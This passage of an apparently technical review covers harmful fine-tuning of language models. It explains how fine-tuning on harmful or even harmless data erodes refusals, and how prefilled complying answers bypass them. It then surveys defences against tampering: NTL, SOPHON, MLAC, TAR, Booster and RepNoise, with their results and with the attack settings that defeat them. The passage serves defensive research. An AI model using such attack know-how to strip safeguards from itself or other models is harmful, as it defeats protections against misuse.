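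They then imitated customers with no bad intentions by fine-tuning the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of general requests and answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images, making one pass through each dataset. The table shows the percentage of worst-grade answers before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standard instructions to the model.

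| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5, 31.8 | 0.3, 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5, 23.9 | 0.6, 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0.0, 18.8 |

These losses are much smaller than those from harmful data, but a business could cause them without noticing. For Llama, the team used the officially recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the data did not always. In every case, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals.

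### Hidden abilities and first tokens

A hundred examples are too few to teach a model much about malware, and Yang and colleagues' training data did not cover the subject. The attacked models must have drawn on what they had learned before safety alignment, which had hidden the ability without removing it. The unchanged capability scores and the earlier finding that base models almost never refuse both fit this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because it comes only from the models' answers. Researchers later looked for harmful information in models' internal features when they tested RepNoise, a defence from 2024.

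A related explanation is that safety alignment mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, attributes this finding to later work by Qi and others. Such a change would be easy to reverse because the loss function corrects unlikely tokens most strongly. Suppose an aligned model gives the first token of a complying answer a probability of 0.001, but gives each later token 0.8. Training on that answer raises the score of each correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This is 0.999 for the first token and 0.2 for the others. The strongest correction therefore falls on the first token, where complying and refusing diverge, and the rest of the answer needs little change.

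Two of the 2023 experiments support this account. The unmodified Llama 2-Chat models refused almost every request in a standard test. When Lermen and colleagues supplied the opening words of a complying answer and left out the usual system instructions, refusals fell to between 35 and 55 per cent, with no change to the models' parameters. The ten harmless examples used by Qi and colleagues also trained agreeable openings, but they changed the model's description of itself at the same time, so they do not isolate the effect of the opening. Yang and colleagues saw answers that began with a refusal and then complied, which shows that the opening does not always determine the rest of the answer.

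### A small share of the weights

Refusals may also depend on relatively few parameters. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite a pruning experiment in which deleting a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while deleting a random 3 per cent had a negligible effect.

This would explain why an attacker can succeed with so little training, but it makes the damage from harmless data harder to understand. If refusals depend on $d$ directions among $n$ parameters, a random update has only about $d/n$ of its squared length along those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of 3 billion parameters, that is one part in 3 million. Training on an unrelated task should almost always miss the sensitive directions.

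Updates from real training are not random. Paramkusham cites Ponkshe and colleagues, who found that the directions important for safety are not linearly separable from those for general capabilities. If so, almost any useful training would disturb refusals directly.

### How training could drift into sensitive directions

Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless training might cause a model to forget its alignment or to favour helpfulness over caution. Springer and colleagues offer a mathematical account in which training misses the sensitive directions at first and then curves towards them.

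They measure alignment by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers. If fine-tuning moves the parameters from $\theta^*$ by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, this measure falls by about

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly the model's predictions on alignment data change when the parameters move in each direction. Alignment is fragile, according to the theory, when three conditions hold:

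1. A few directions account for nearly all of the sensitivity in $F$.
2. The first fine-tuning step has almost no component along those directions, at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them, with a strength of at least $\gamma$.

If $P$ keeps only the part of a movement that lies along the sensitive directions, then early in training

$$\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\rVert \;\ge\; \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

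where $t$ is training time. The drift grows with the square of time, and the loss of alignment grows with the square of the drift, so the loss grows with the fourth power of time.

A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. Let $u$ be a parameter that the new task depends on and $s$ one that refusals depend on, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-u - 0.02us$. The slope of the loss along $s$ is $-0.02u$, which is zero at the start, so the first step changes only $u$. As $u$ grows, training increases $s$ as well. After time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $0.01t^2$. If moving $s$ reduces alignment by $50s^2$, the damage is about $0.005t^4$, which is 0.005 at $t=1$, 0.08 at $t=2$ and 1.28 at $t=4$. Refusals would seem stable for a while and then appear to fail suddenly.

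If the theory is right, a defence that identifies the sensitive directions once and blocks movement along them will fail, because both the directions and the path of training change. The defence would have to keep recalculating the directions.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable, but their proof covers only early training, and only models and tasks that meet the three conditions. In their experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a few directions dominated the estimated Fisher matrices, as the first condition requires. They did not measure the curvature in the third condition, which they say would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction.

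Researchers tested a simpler overlap score, which estimates how much of the change in a model's weights lies along sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was high for openly harmful data and for bad medical and risky financial advice, and much lower for ordinary harmless data. It failed to pick out 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected as especially damaging, and with LoRA it showed no clear relation to harmfulness. A provider would also have to finish fine-tuning before calculating the score, because it requires the changed weights.

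*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal. Earlier work had blamed weakened refusals on a few unusual training examples whose updates conflict with safety. The paper finds that such examples are enough to weaken refusals, but that refusals also weaken without them, so a provider can't fully prevent the problem by filtering them out.

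The two geometric accounts are not obviously consistent. Springer and colleagues place alignment in sharply curved directions, whereas *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that alignment flattens the relevant geometry and that harmless training sharpens it again in the late layers. Both could be true if alignment lowers overall sensitivity but leaves most of the remaining sensitivity in a few directions.

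### Similarity between alignment data and later data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the alignment data helped explain why refusals weakened. They suspected that refusals would be less durable if this data resembled the data a customer later used for fine-tuning.

An early experiment suggested that the format of fine-tuning data affects how much it weakens refusals. Researchers sorted the Alpaca dataset into 20 groups of examples with similar internal features, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group of requests for lists. This weakened refusals more than fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples that an existing method had selected for their resemblance to harmful data.

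To control the alignment data in the main experiment, the researchers started from the base versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained these on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with alignment data, which was made up of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. They chose the alignment data by comparing each example's features at its last token with those of examples from the later task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One version of each model was trained with the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar examples, another with the least similar, and a third with a random selection.

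They then fine-tuned every version on later data, including Alpaca, the SAMSum set of chat summaries, and 100 harmful pairs from Qi and colleagues. The table shows some of the resulting harmful scores in per cent.

| Model, alignment examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
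| 7B, 5,000 | Harmful pairs | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| 7B, 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| 13B, 1,000 | Harmful pairs | 89.3 | 84.0 | 77.7 |

Less similar alignment data usually gave safer models. The paper's headline reduction of up to 10.33 percentage points matches the result for the 13B model after fine-tuning on SAMSum. But the 13B versions already differed in safety before any later fine-tuning. Those with 5,000 alignment examples averaged 16.7 per cent with similar data and 10.3 per cent with dissimilar data, so more than half of that gap may have existed from the start. The 7B versions are a fairer test because they started out almost equal. After harmless fine-tuning, their gaps were between 3 and 7 points.

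Gaps of that size are hard to distinguish from chance. The spacing of the scores implies about 300 test prompts, so sampling error alone can shift a score near 40 per cent by about 5.5 points either way. The main results have no error bars, and in one case randomly selected data did 8 points worse than the most similar data. The amount of alignment data mattered more. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model scored 55.3 per cent with no alignment data and 32.3 per cent with all 7,700 examples, which was better than with any selection of 5,000.

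The effect was least reliable against a deliberate attack. After training on the harmful pairs, the 7B model with 5,000 dissimilar examples was slightly worse than the one with 5,000 similar examples, and with 1,000 examples the two were nearly equal. Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping alignment data private so attackers cannot imitate it. Their experiments support this advice only indirectly, because they varied the defender's data and not the attacker's.

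Springer and colleagues argue that the damage depends on the task, not on similarity. The two papers measure different things: one compares the features of training examples, and the other compares a change in weights with the directions that matter for refusals. Similar examples might well produce overlapping changes in the weights, but neither paper tests whether they do.

### Medicine, law and finance

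Many organisations fine-tune models for professional fields, where the training data differ from general chat. Paramkusham used LoRA to adapt three small models to medicine (exam questions and research abstracts), law (cases and contracts) or finance (questions and news). He then gave them 200 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it had one of 24 stock phrases near the beginning. The table shows the percentage of requests that the models did not refuse, averaged over three training runs.

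| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

The third model, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before the adaptation. The average increase across the other two was 3.3 percentage points, including runs on versions of the data with misleading statements added. Results varied between runs, and the rise for Llama in medicine was only slightly larger than the spread across its three runs.

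An earlier version of the paper reported that legal training caused Llama's refusals to collapse, leaving 70.2 per cent of harmful requests unrefused. Paramkusham later found that the phrase search had missed refusals in which the model wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe. Correcting this reduced the figure to 10.2 per cent, although the September 2026 version still contains the old conclusion that refusals collapsed. Even the corrected figures may overstate the harm, because they include useless answers.

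### Where refusals survived

Legal training is the clearest case in which fine-tuning on harmless data did little damage, with changes of less than 2 percentage points for both aligned models. The legal tasks, choosing a court's holding from five options or extracting clauses from a contract, have little in common with answering a request in conversation. But the medical data also consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, and training on it noticeably weakened Gemma's refusals. Paramkusham varied subject, format and text length together, so his results cannot show which of them preserved the refusals.

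Training on general conversation weakened Gemma's refusals more than training on any of the professional data. When Paramkusham trained it on 10,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations from Anthropic, the share of harmful requests that it did not refuse rose from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. He had intended this as safety training, but most of the responses were helpful answers rather than refusals. The comparison with the professional data is imperfect because this training also adjusted more parts of the network.

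In one experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, adding refusals to the fine-tuning data greatly lowered the model's harmful score. Their 7B model with the full alignment data scored 3.3 per cent at first and 29.7 per cent after fine-tuning on SAMSum. When refusals and other safety examples made up 3 per cent of the SAMSum data, the score after fine-tuning was 2.7 per cent. The benefit depended on the task, as the score was still 21.7 per cent with the same proportion in Alpaca.

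The effect of harmful data on refusals also depends on the training settings. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that LoRA settings that removed Llama-2's refusals were not enough for Llama-3, which needed a higher learning rate even though its alignment was weaker to begin with.

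## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning, 2022 to 2024

The NTL objective measures target loss only on the model as its owner releases it. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "non-fine-tunable learning" for training that must also withstand later fine-tuning, and treats NTL as the special case in which the fine-tuning step leaves the model unchanged.

They tested the difference with CAFormer, an image classifier they had trained on ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. The target domain was CIFAR10. The table shows accuracy in per cent when an attacker fine-tunes every parameter on CIFAR10.

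| Model | Source accuracy | Target, no fine-tuning | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network, trained from scratch | – | – | 49.1 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| No protection | 99.6 | 9.3 | 42.8 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| NTL | 90.2 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| SOPHON | 96.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

Before fine-tuning, even the unprotected model scores no better than chance, because the same class numbers refer to different classes in the two datasets, so a test at release doesn't distinguish the protected models from the unprotected one. NTL delayed the attacker by about one pass through the data and made almost no difference by the end. An attacker can always train a new network, as in the top row, so Deng and colleagues count a defence as successful if fine-tuning the protected model works no better than training from scratch.

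### The two-loop method

SOPHON and three related methods train a model against attacks that the defender simulates. Most of them repeat the following steps many times:

1. Copy the model's current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on target data for a few steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure the copy's performance on other target data.
4. Change the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while keeping the source loss low. This is the outer loop. The copy is no longer needed.

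Deng and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t,\;\phi\sim\Phi}\big[\mathcal{L}(\phi(f_\theta)(x))\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a fine-tuning procedure from a collection $\Phi$ that an attacker might use, and $\mu$ is the weight on source performance. If $\phi$ leaves the model unchanged, this is the general NTL objective again. The idea reverses model-agnostic meta-learning, a 2017 technique that looks for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly.

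Step 4 is the expensive one. Let $h$ be the loss on target data, and suppose the attacker takes one step with learning rate $\alpha$, reaching $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla h(\theta)$. The gradient of the attacker's final loss with respect to the original weights is

$$\nabla_\theta\, h(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha\nabla^2 h(\theta)\big)\,\nabla h(\theta')$$

The Hessian matrix $\nabla^2 h$ describes how the slope along each parameter changes as every other parameter changes. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Software can avoid writing out the matrix, but only by backpropagating through every inner step, which uses a lot of memory. A first-order approximation omits the Hessian and applies the gradient at the fine-tuned copy, $\nabla h(\theta')$, directly to the original weights. SOPHON, TAR and Booster use this approximation, and Deng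 and colleagues acknowledge that it may make the result less accurate.

The defender still has to run the simulated attacks. SOPHON's default settings use 800 rounds, each with three attacks of 50 steps, for a total of 120,000 fine-tuning steps. Deng and colleagues used three A100 GPUs for models of at most 54 million parameters.

### One simulated step by hand

Suppose that a language model's harmful loss depends on one parameter, $w$:

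$$h(w) = \begin{cases} w^2/2 & \text{if } w < 0 \\ 4w^2/(1+w^2) & \text{if } w \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The loss is zero at $w = 0$, where the model reproduces complying answers perfectly. It rises more and more steeply as $w$ decreases from 0, and levels off just below 4 as $w$ increases. The attacker takes one step with a learning rate of 0.5, so $w' = w - 0.5\,h'(w)$.

| $w$ at release | Harmful loss at release | Slope | $w'$ after one step | Harmful loss after one step |
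|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.846 | 0.059 | 4.970 | 3.844 |

If the defender considers any loss below 3 unsafe, both models are acceptable at release, and the one at −4 looks much safer. One step of training makes that model unsafe but barely changes the one at 5. Maximising the loss after the attack instead of at release would therefore change the defender's choice from −4 to 5.

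The flat region delays the attack but does not prevent it. The attacker needs roughly 45 steps to bring the loss from 5 to below 3, and the loss then drops sharply within a few more steps. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay.

At −4 in the example, the exact gradient of the loss after the attack is $(1 - 0.5)\times(-2) = -1$. The first-order approximation gives −2, which has the right direction but twice the size.

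### MLAC and self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, had already applied the two-loop method to a small text model. They wanted to release a model that is useful for its intended task but no better than an untrained network as a starting point for a harmful one. They define its remaining value to an attacker with $n$ training examples as

$$\mathcal{E}^n_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

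where $\mathcal{M}$ measures performance on the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures that the attacker can try, and $\theta^r$ is a random set of weights. A value of zero or less means that the attacker gains nothing from the released model. The two maxima matter because they give the attacker the best result from a search, not the result of one arbitrary setting.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), minimises

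$$\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss on the desired task and $\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_k)$ is the loss on the harmful task after $k$ simulated steps. The simulated attacker improves as well, since the outer loop trains its output layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed. Teaching the model to swap the two labels would also raise the loss, but an attacker could reverse that as easily as DSO's shifted digits. MLAC therefore adjusts the attacker's outputs to fit the correct labels as well as possible before it measures the loss.

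Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, using professional biographies from the "Bias in Bios" collection. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the harmful task was identifying their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC training, each attacker ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of steps and frozen layers. The attackers could also choose their settings using the evaluation data, which made the test harder for the defence.

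The fine-tuned MLAC models were almost exactly as bad at identifying gender as networks trained from random weights, at every amount of data tested. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues compared MLAC with adversarial censoring, an older method that removes information about gender from the model's features without simulating fine-tuning. Adversarial censoring had no apparent effect on the attackers' results.

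With few examples, the MLAC model learned the desired task, identifying professions, better than ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues note that this comparison favours MLAC because it had already trained on professions. They also acknowledge that they tested only one pair of tasks on a tiny model, that the defender needs data for every harmful task it wants to block, and that they had not tried attacks with adapters. The attackers' biographies came from the same collection as the defender's, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against harmful data from elsewhere.

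### SOPHON and losses with a natural end point

SOPHON alternates between suppressing the model's performance on the target after simulated fine-tuning and training it normally on the source. Each simulated attack uses a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. Some attacks start from the whole model, while others discard its final layer. Deng and colleagues sum the suppression loss over every step of every attack, so the model is trained to resist throughout an attack and not just at its end.

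Deng and colleagues first had to keep the loss from diverging, a problem that Wang and colleagues had handled with a cap in the original NTL. As with a language model's tokens, the slope of the usual loss has size $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class. Maximising the loss therefore pushes the model harder as $p$ approaches zero, when training should be settling down. In several of Deng and colleagues' trials, the loss diverged or became too large for the computer to represent.

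SOPHON has two alternative losses for classifiers. Inverse cross-entropy minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to that class's logit has size $p$, which equals that of the usual loss at $p = 0.5$ but is 0.01 instead of 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The other loss aims for equal class probabilities. It requires no target labels, but it suppresses every classification task on the target images, whereas inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the task that the labels define. For face photographs, inverse cross-entropy could block racial classification alone, while the other loss could block all classification of faces.

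For image generation, Deng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which makes pictures by repeatedly predicting the noise in an image and removing it. SOPHON trains the model to predict zero noise on target images, so it leaves the noise in place. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers with the replacement losses more than 200 times without any instability.

With image classifiers, SOPHON kept target accuracy between 8.8 and 19.6 per cent on five target datasets after 20 passes of fine-tuning. Across five network designs, the highest target accuracy was 18.0 per cent. SOPHON was also meant to make a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 useless for faces. After 20 passes over photographs of celebrities, the protected model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a new model. The protected model's error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

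These results depend heavily on the attacker's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simulated attacks all used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, but the standard test used a simpler optimiser, Momentum, which barely improved target accuracy. With three adaptive optimisers, including Adam, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues ran another 30. Accuracy then reached 78.8 per cent with Adadelta and 75.6 per cent with Adam. With Adagrad it averaged 49.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 32 points across runs.

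Fine-tuning the protected model with Adam or Adadelta scored 10 to 13 percentage points higher than training from scratch. Deng and colleagues stress that this took 40 to 50 passes, about ten times the effort. Under the immunisation conditions, that is weak resistance, which an attacker with a moderate budget could overcome. The defender and attacker also used separate halves of the same target dataset, which is the easier form of generalisation. Hong and colleagues later scored SOPHON alongside NTL methods in their benchmark.

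Deng and colleagues did not test text models, and their experiments with LoRA were only preliminary.

### TAR and open-weight language models

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, scaled the two-loop method up to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), begins with an ordinary safeguard and then trains it to survive simulated attacks:

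$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is a loss computed on dangerous material after the attack. To preserve ordinary ability, the other term combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for any change in the model's internal features $h_\theta(x)$ from those of the initially safeguarded model $\theta_{G_0}$.

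When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's prediction loss, the trained model's loss was enormous for the first few steps of the attack and low afterwards. The one-parameter example allows the same false solution. At $w = -10$ the loss is 50, but three steps reduce it to 12.5, 3.1 and 0.8. For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack, spreading them as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. Entropy has a maximum, about 11.76 for this model's vocabulary, and maximising it kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

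The simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, and the main training ran for 750 rounds on eight A100 GPUs. To save computation, TAR treats each intermediate point of a simulated attack as the end of a shorter attack, and measures the loss at only some of these points.

The main experiment concerned knowledge rather than refusals. It used WMDP, 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biological safeguard and 24 each on the chemical and cyber safeguards, most of them 500 steps long. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data. The table compares TAR with LLMU, which raises the loss on dangerous material but does not simulate attacks. It gives percentage accuracy on WMDP before the attacks and on average after them, and on unrelated MMLU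 subjects before any attack.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, LLMU before and after | WMDP, TAR before and after | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 29.9, 61.3 | 28.1, 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 30.1, 44.3 | 28.4, 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 27.6, 41.3 | 23.6, 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The two defences look similar at release, but only TAR's survives most of the attacks. TAR lowers MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which is a serious failure of stability. Reducing the weight on resistance in biology, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, from 4 to 1 raised MMLU accuracy to 62.5 per cent but also raised WMDP accuracy after the attacks to 39.9 per cent.

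Removing one stage of TAR at a time shows which stage makes the model safe at release and which keeps it safe after an attack. A model with only the initial safeguard scored 27.3 per cent in biology before the attacks and 61.6 per cent after them. A model trained against simulated attacks without the initial safeguard scored 47.3 per cent before and 35.5 per cent after. This second model was much less safe at release but almost as resistant to attack as the full version.

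TAR's resistance also depends on which attacks the defender simulates. An early version was vulnerable to an attacker who mixed harmless and dangerous data in two stages, and its accuracy after such attacks averaged 58.7 per cent. Adding a similar attack to the simulation reduced this to 29.7 per cent. Resistance to LoRA and to unfamiliar learning rates remained uneven. TAR did resist attacks much longer than the 64 simulated steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that longer simulations gave longer protection. After an outside retest, they confirmed that between 500 and 1,000 steps, results came to depend on the order of the training data.

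The biology model could still be fine-tuned on harmless data. Two passes over economics texts raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 per cent. But attacks that failed to recover dangerous knowledge also left the model with low general ability, and a well-meaning user whose data included some of the blocked material could cause the same damage. CTRAP, a defence from 2025, is designed to cause such damage.

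TAR did much less to protect refusals. Here the simulated attacker trained on harmful answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was a DPO loss that rewarded the model for still preferring refusals after this training. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks with 541 harmful conversations that the defence had not used. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreaks on HarmBench and the quality of ordinary conversation on MT-Bench, scored out of 10.

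| Model | MT-Bench | Jailbreaks before fine-tuning | Jailbreaks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

Representation rerouting pushes the model's features for harmful requests away from their original directions. The model trained this way was the safest of these models at release but the most harmful after fine-tuning. TAR showed the opposite pattern, but its 8.6-point improvement over the original model is small for the loss in conversational quality, and nearly two-thirds of jailbreaks still succeeded.

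Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR only against supervised fine-tuning, and they warn that larger models would require more efficient training. They present TAR as a way to make attacks harder, not as complete protection.

### Booster and the fall in harmful loss

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single step and aim to make it less effective. Their method is meant for fine-tuning services whose customers may supply partly harmful data. It minimises

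$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\Big(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\Big)\right)$$

where $w$ now stands for all the model's weights, $f$ is the loss on alignment data and $h$ is the harmful loss. The expression in large brackets is the fall in harmful loss caused by one step of length $\alpha$. With the first-order approximation, each update needs three gradients: one on alignment data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the simulated step.

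Huang and colleagues had first tried to maximise harmful loss after the step, following TAR's general design, but the loss exploded and the model answered every prompt by repeating one word. Penalising the fall in harmful loss avoids this, but it is a different aim, because a small fall does not require a high loss. In the one-parameter example, the fall is 6 at $w = -4$, about 0.002 at $w = 5$, and zero at $w = 0$, where the model complies perfectly. The penalty alone would not rule out that last model, so Booster relies on the alignment loss to keep the refusals. Consistent with this, Booster's harmful loss started relatively low and fell slowly during fine-tuning, while an ordinarily aligned model's started high but fell quickly and was lower than Booster's by 2,000 steps.

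For the main tests, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful ones from BeaverTails. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the model on SST2, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative, with other BeaverTails examples mixed in. The table shows harmful scores, in per cent, on 1,000 new requests.

| Customer's data | Ordinary alignment | Booster |
|---|---|---|
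| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3 | 50.9 |

Accuracy on SST2 was about 93 per cent for both methods at the default setting of 1,000 examples, 10 per cent of them harmful. Booster also reduced the harmful score of Gemma2-9B from 64.3 to 11.2 per cent. But its protection weakens as the number of harmful examples grows, and 250 were enough to make the model answer half the harmful requests. Huang and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of defences that providers apply before fine-tuning.

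Booster's effectiveness also depends on the customer's task. When the harmless data were general requests and answers from AlpacaEval, Booster lowered the harmful score only from 40.7 to 36.7 per cent. With Lisa, which intervenes during fine-tuning, the score was 14.3 per cent. Lisa needs extra computation for every customer, whereas Booster needs it only once, during alignment. Booster increased alignment time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and GPU memory use from 49.3 to 57.9 gigabytes.

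Booster is sensitive to its settings. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4 per cent, and raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 100 increased it from 5.2 to 77.2. Fifty harmful examples were enough to keep the score at 5.1 per cent, but with 20 it was 54.0. Since those examples and the harmful ones in the customer's data came from the same collection, the low score may not hold for other kinds of harm. The main tests also used one low learning rate for fine-tuning, which only a service provider can enforce. Later tests of TAR and Booster varied the attacker's settings more widely.

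## Removing harmful structure from internal representations, 2024

Simulating attacks during training takes a lot of compute, and the defender has to guess which attacks to simulate. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, a defence that doesn't simulate attacks. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. RepNoise trains the activations for harmful answers to resemble random noise, so that later fine-tuning has little structure to build on. The defence is meant for open-weight and stolen models, which the developer no longer controls.

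Researchers explained the attacks of 2023 by arguing that safety alignment only hides harmful abilities, so a short fine-tuning run can bring them back. If this is right, a lasting defence would have to remove the structure in the model's internal representations that the run relies on.

### The starting point is plain NTL

Rosati and colleagues begin with an objective that they call adversarial loss:

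$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's loss on harmless data and $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is its loss on harmful data. In the main experiments, the harmless data are refusals and other safe answers to the same questions that appear in the harmful data. The formula is the general NTL objective, with alignment data as the source domain, harmful data as the target domain and $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$. Rosati and colleagues use it as a baseline and do not call it NTL. Their baseline results nevertheless test plain NTL on a language model, and they predate the 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues that proposed this use.

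The baseline lacks the full image method's cap on the target loss and its MMD term, which separates the features of the two domains. Wang and colleagues had warned that without the MMD term, training might change only the final classifier, which an attacker can easily retrain.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had already applied the same objective to Llama-2-7b-Chat in a small trial, using 300 harmful questions from BeaverTails. After an attack of 75 steps, GPT-4 still gave the model's answers an average harm grade of 1.22 out of 5, the same as before the defence. But the model stopped producing coherent text during the attack. Asked how to block someone's toilet, it gave no answer after 25 steps and a string of unconnected words after 50. The model also failed to learn a harmless task, so the low grade is weak evidence of whether the objective can protect a working model.

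### Adding noise at every layer

RepNoise adds a third term to the baseline:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The new term, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$, measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Each training step works as follows:

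1. Take a batch of harmful questions, each with a safe answer and a harmful one, and compute the ordinary loss on the safe answers.
2. Run the harmful versions through the model and record the activations at every layer, leaving out the tokens that the two versions share.
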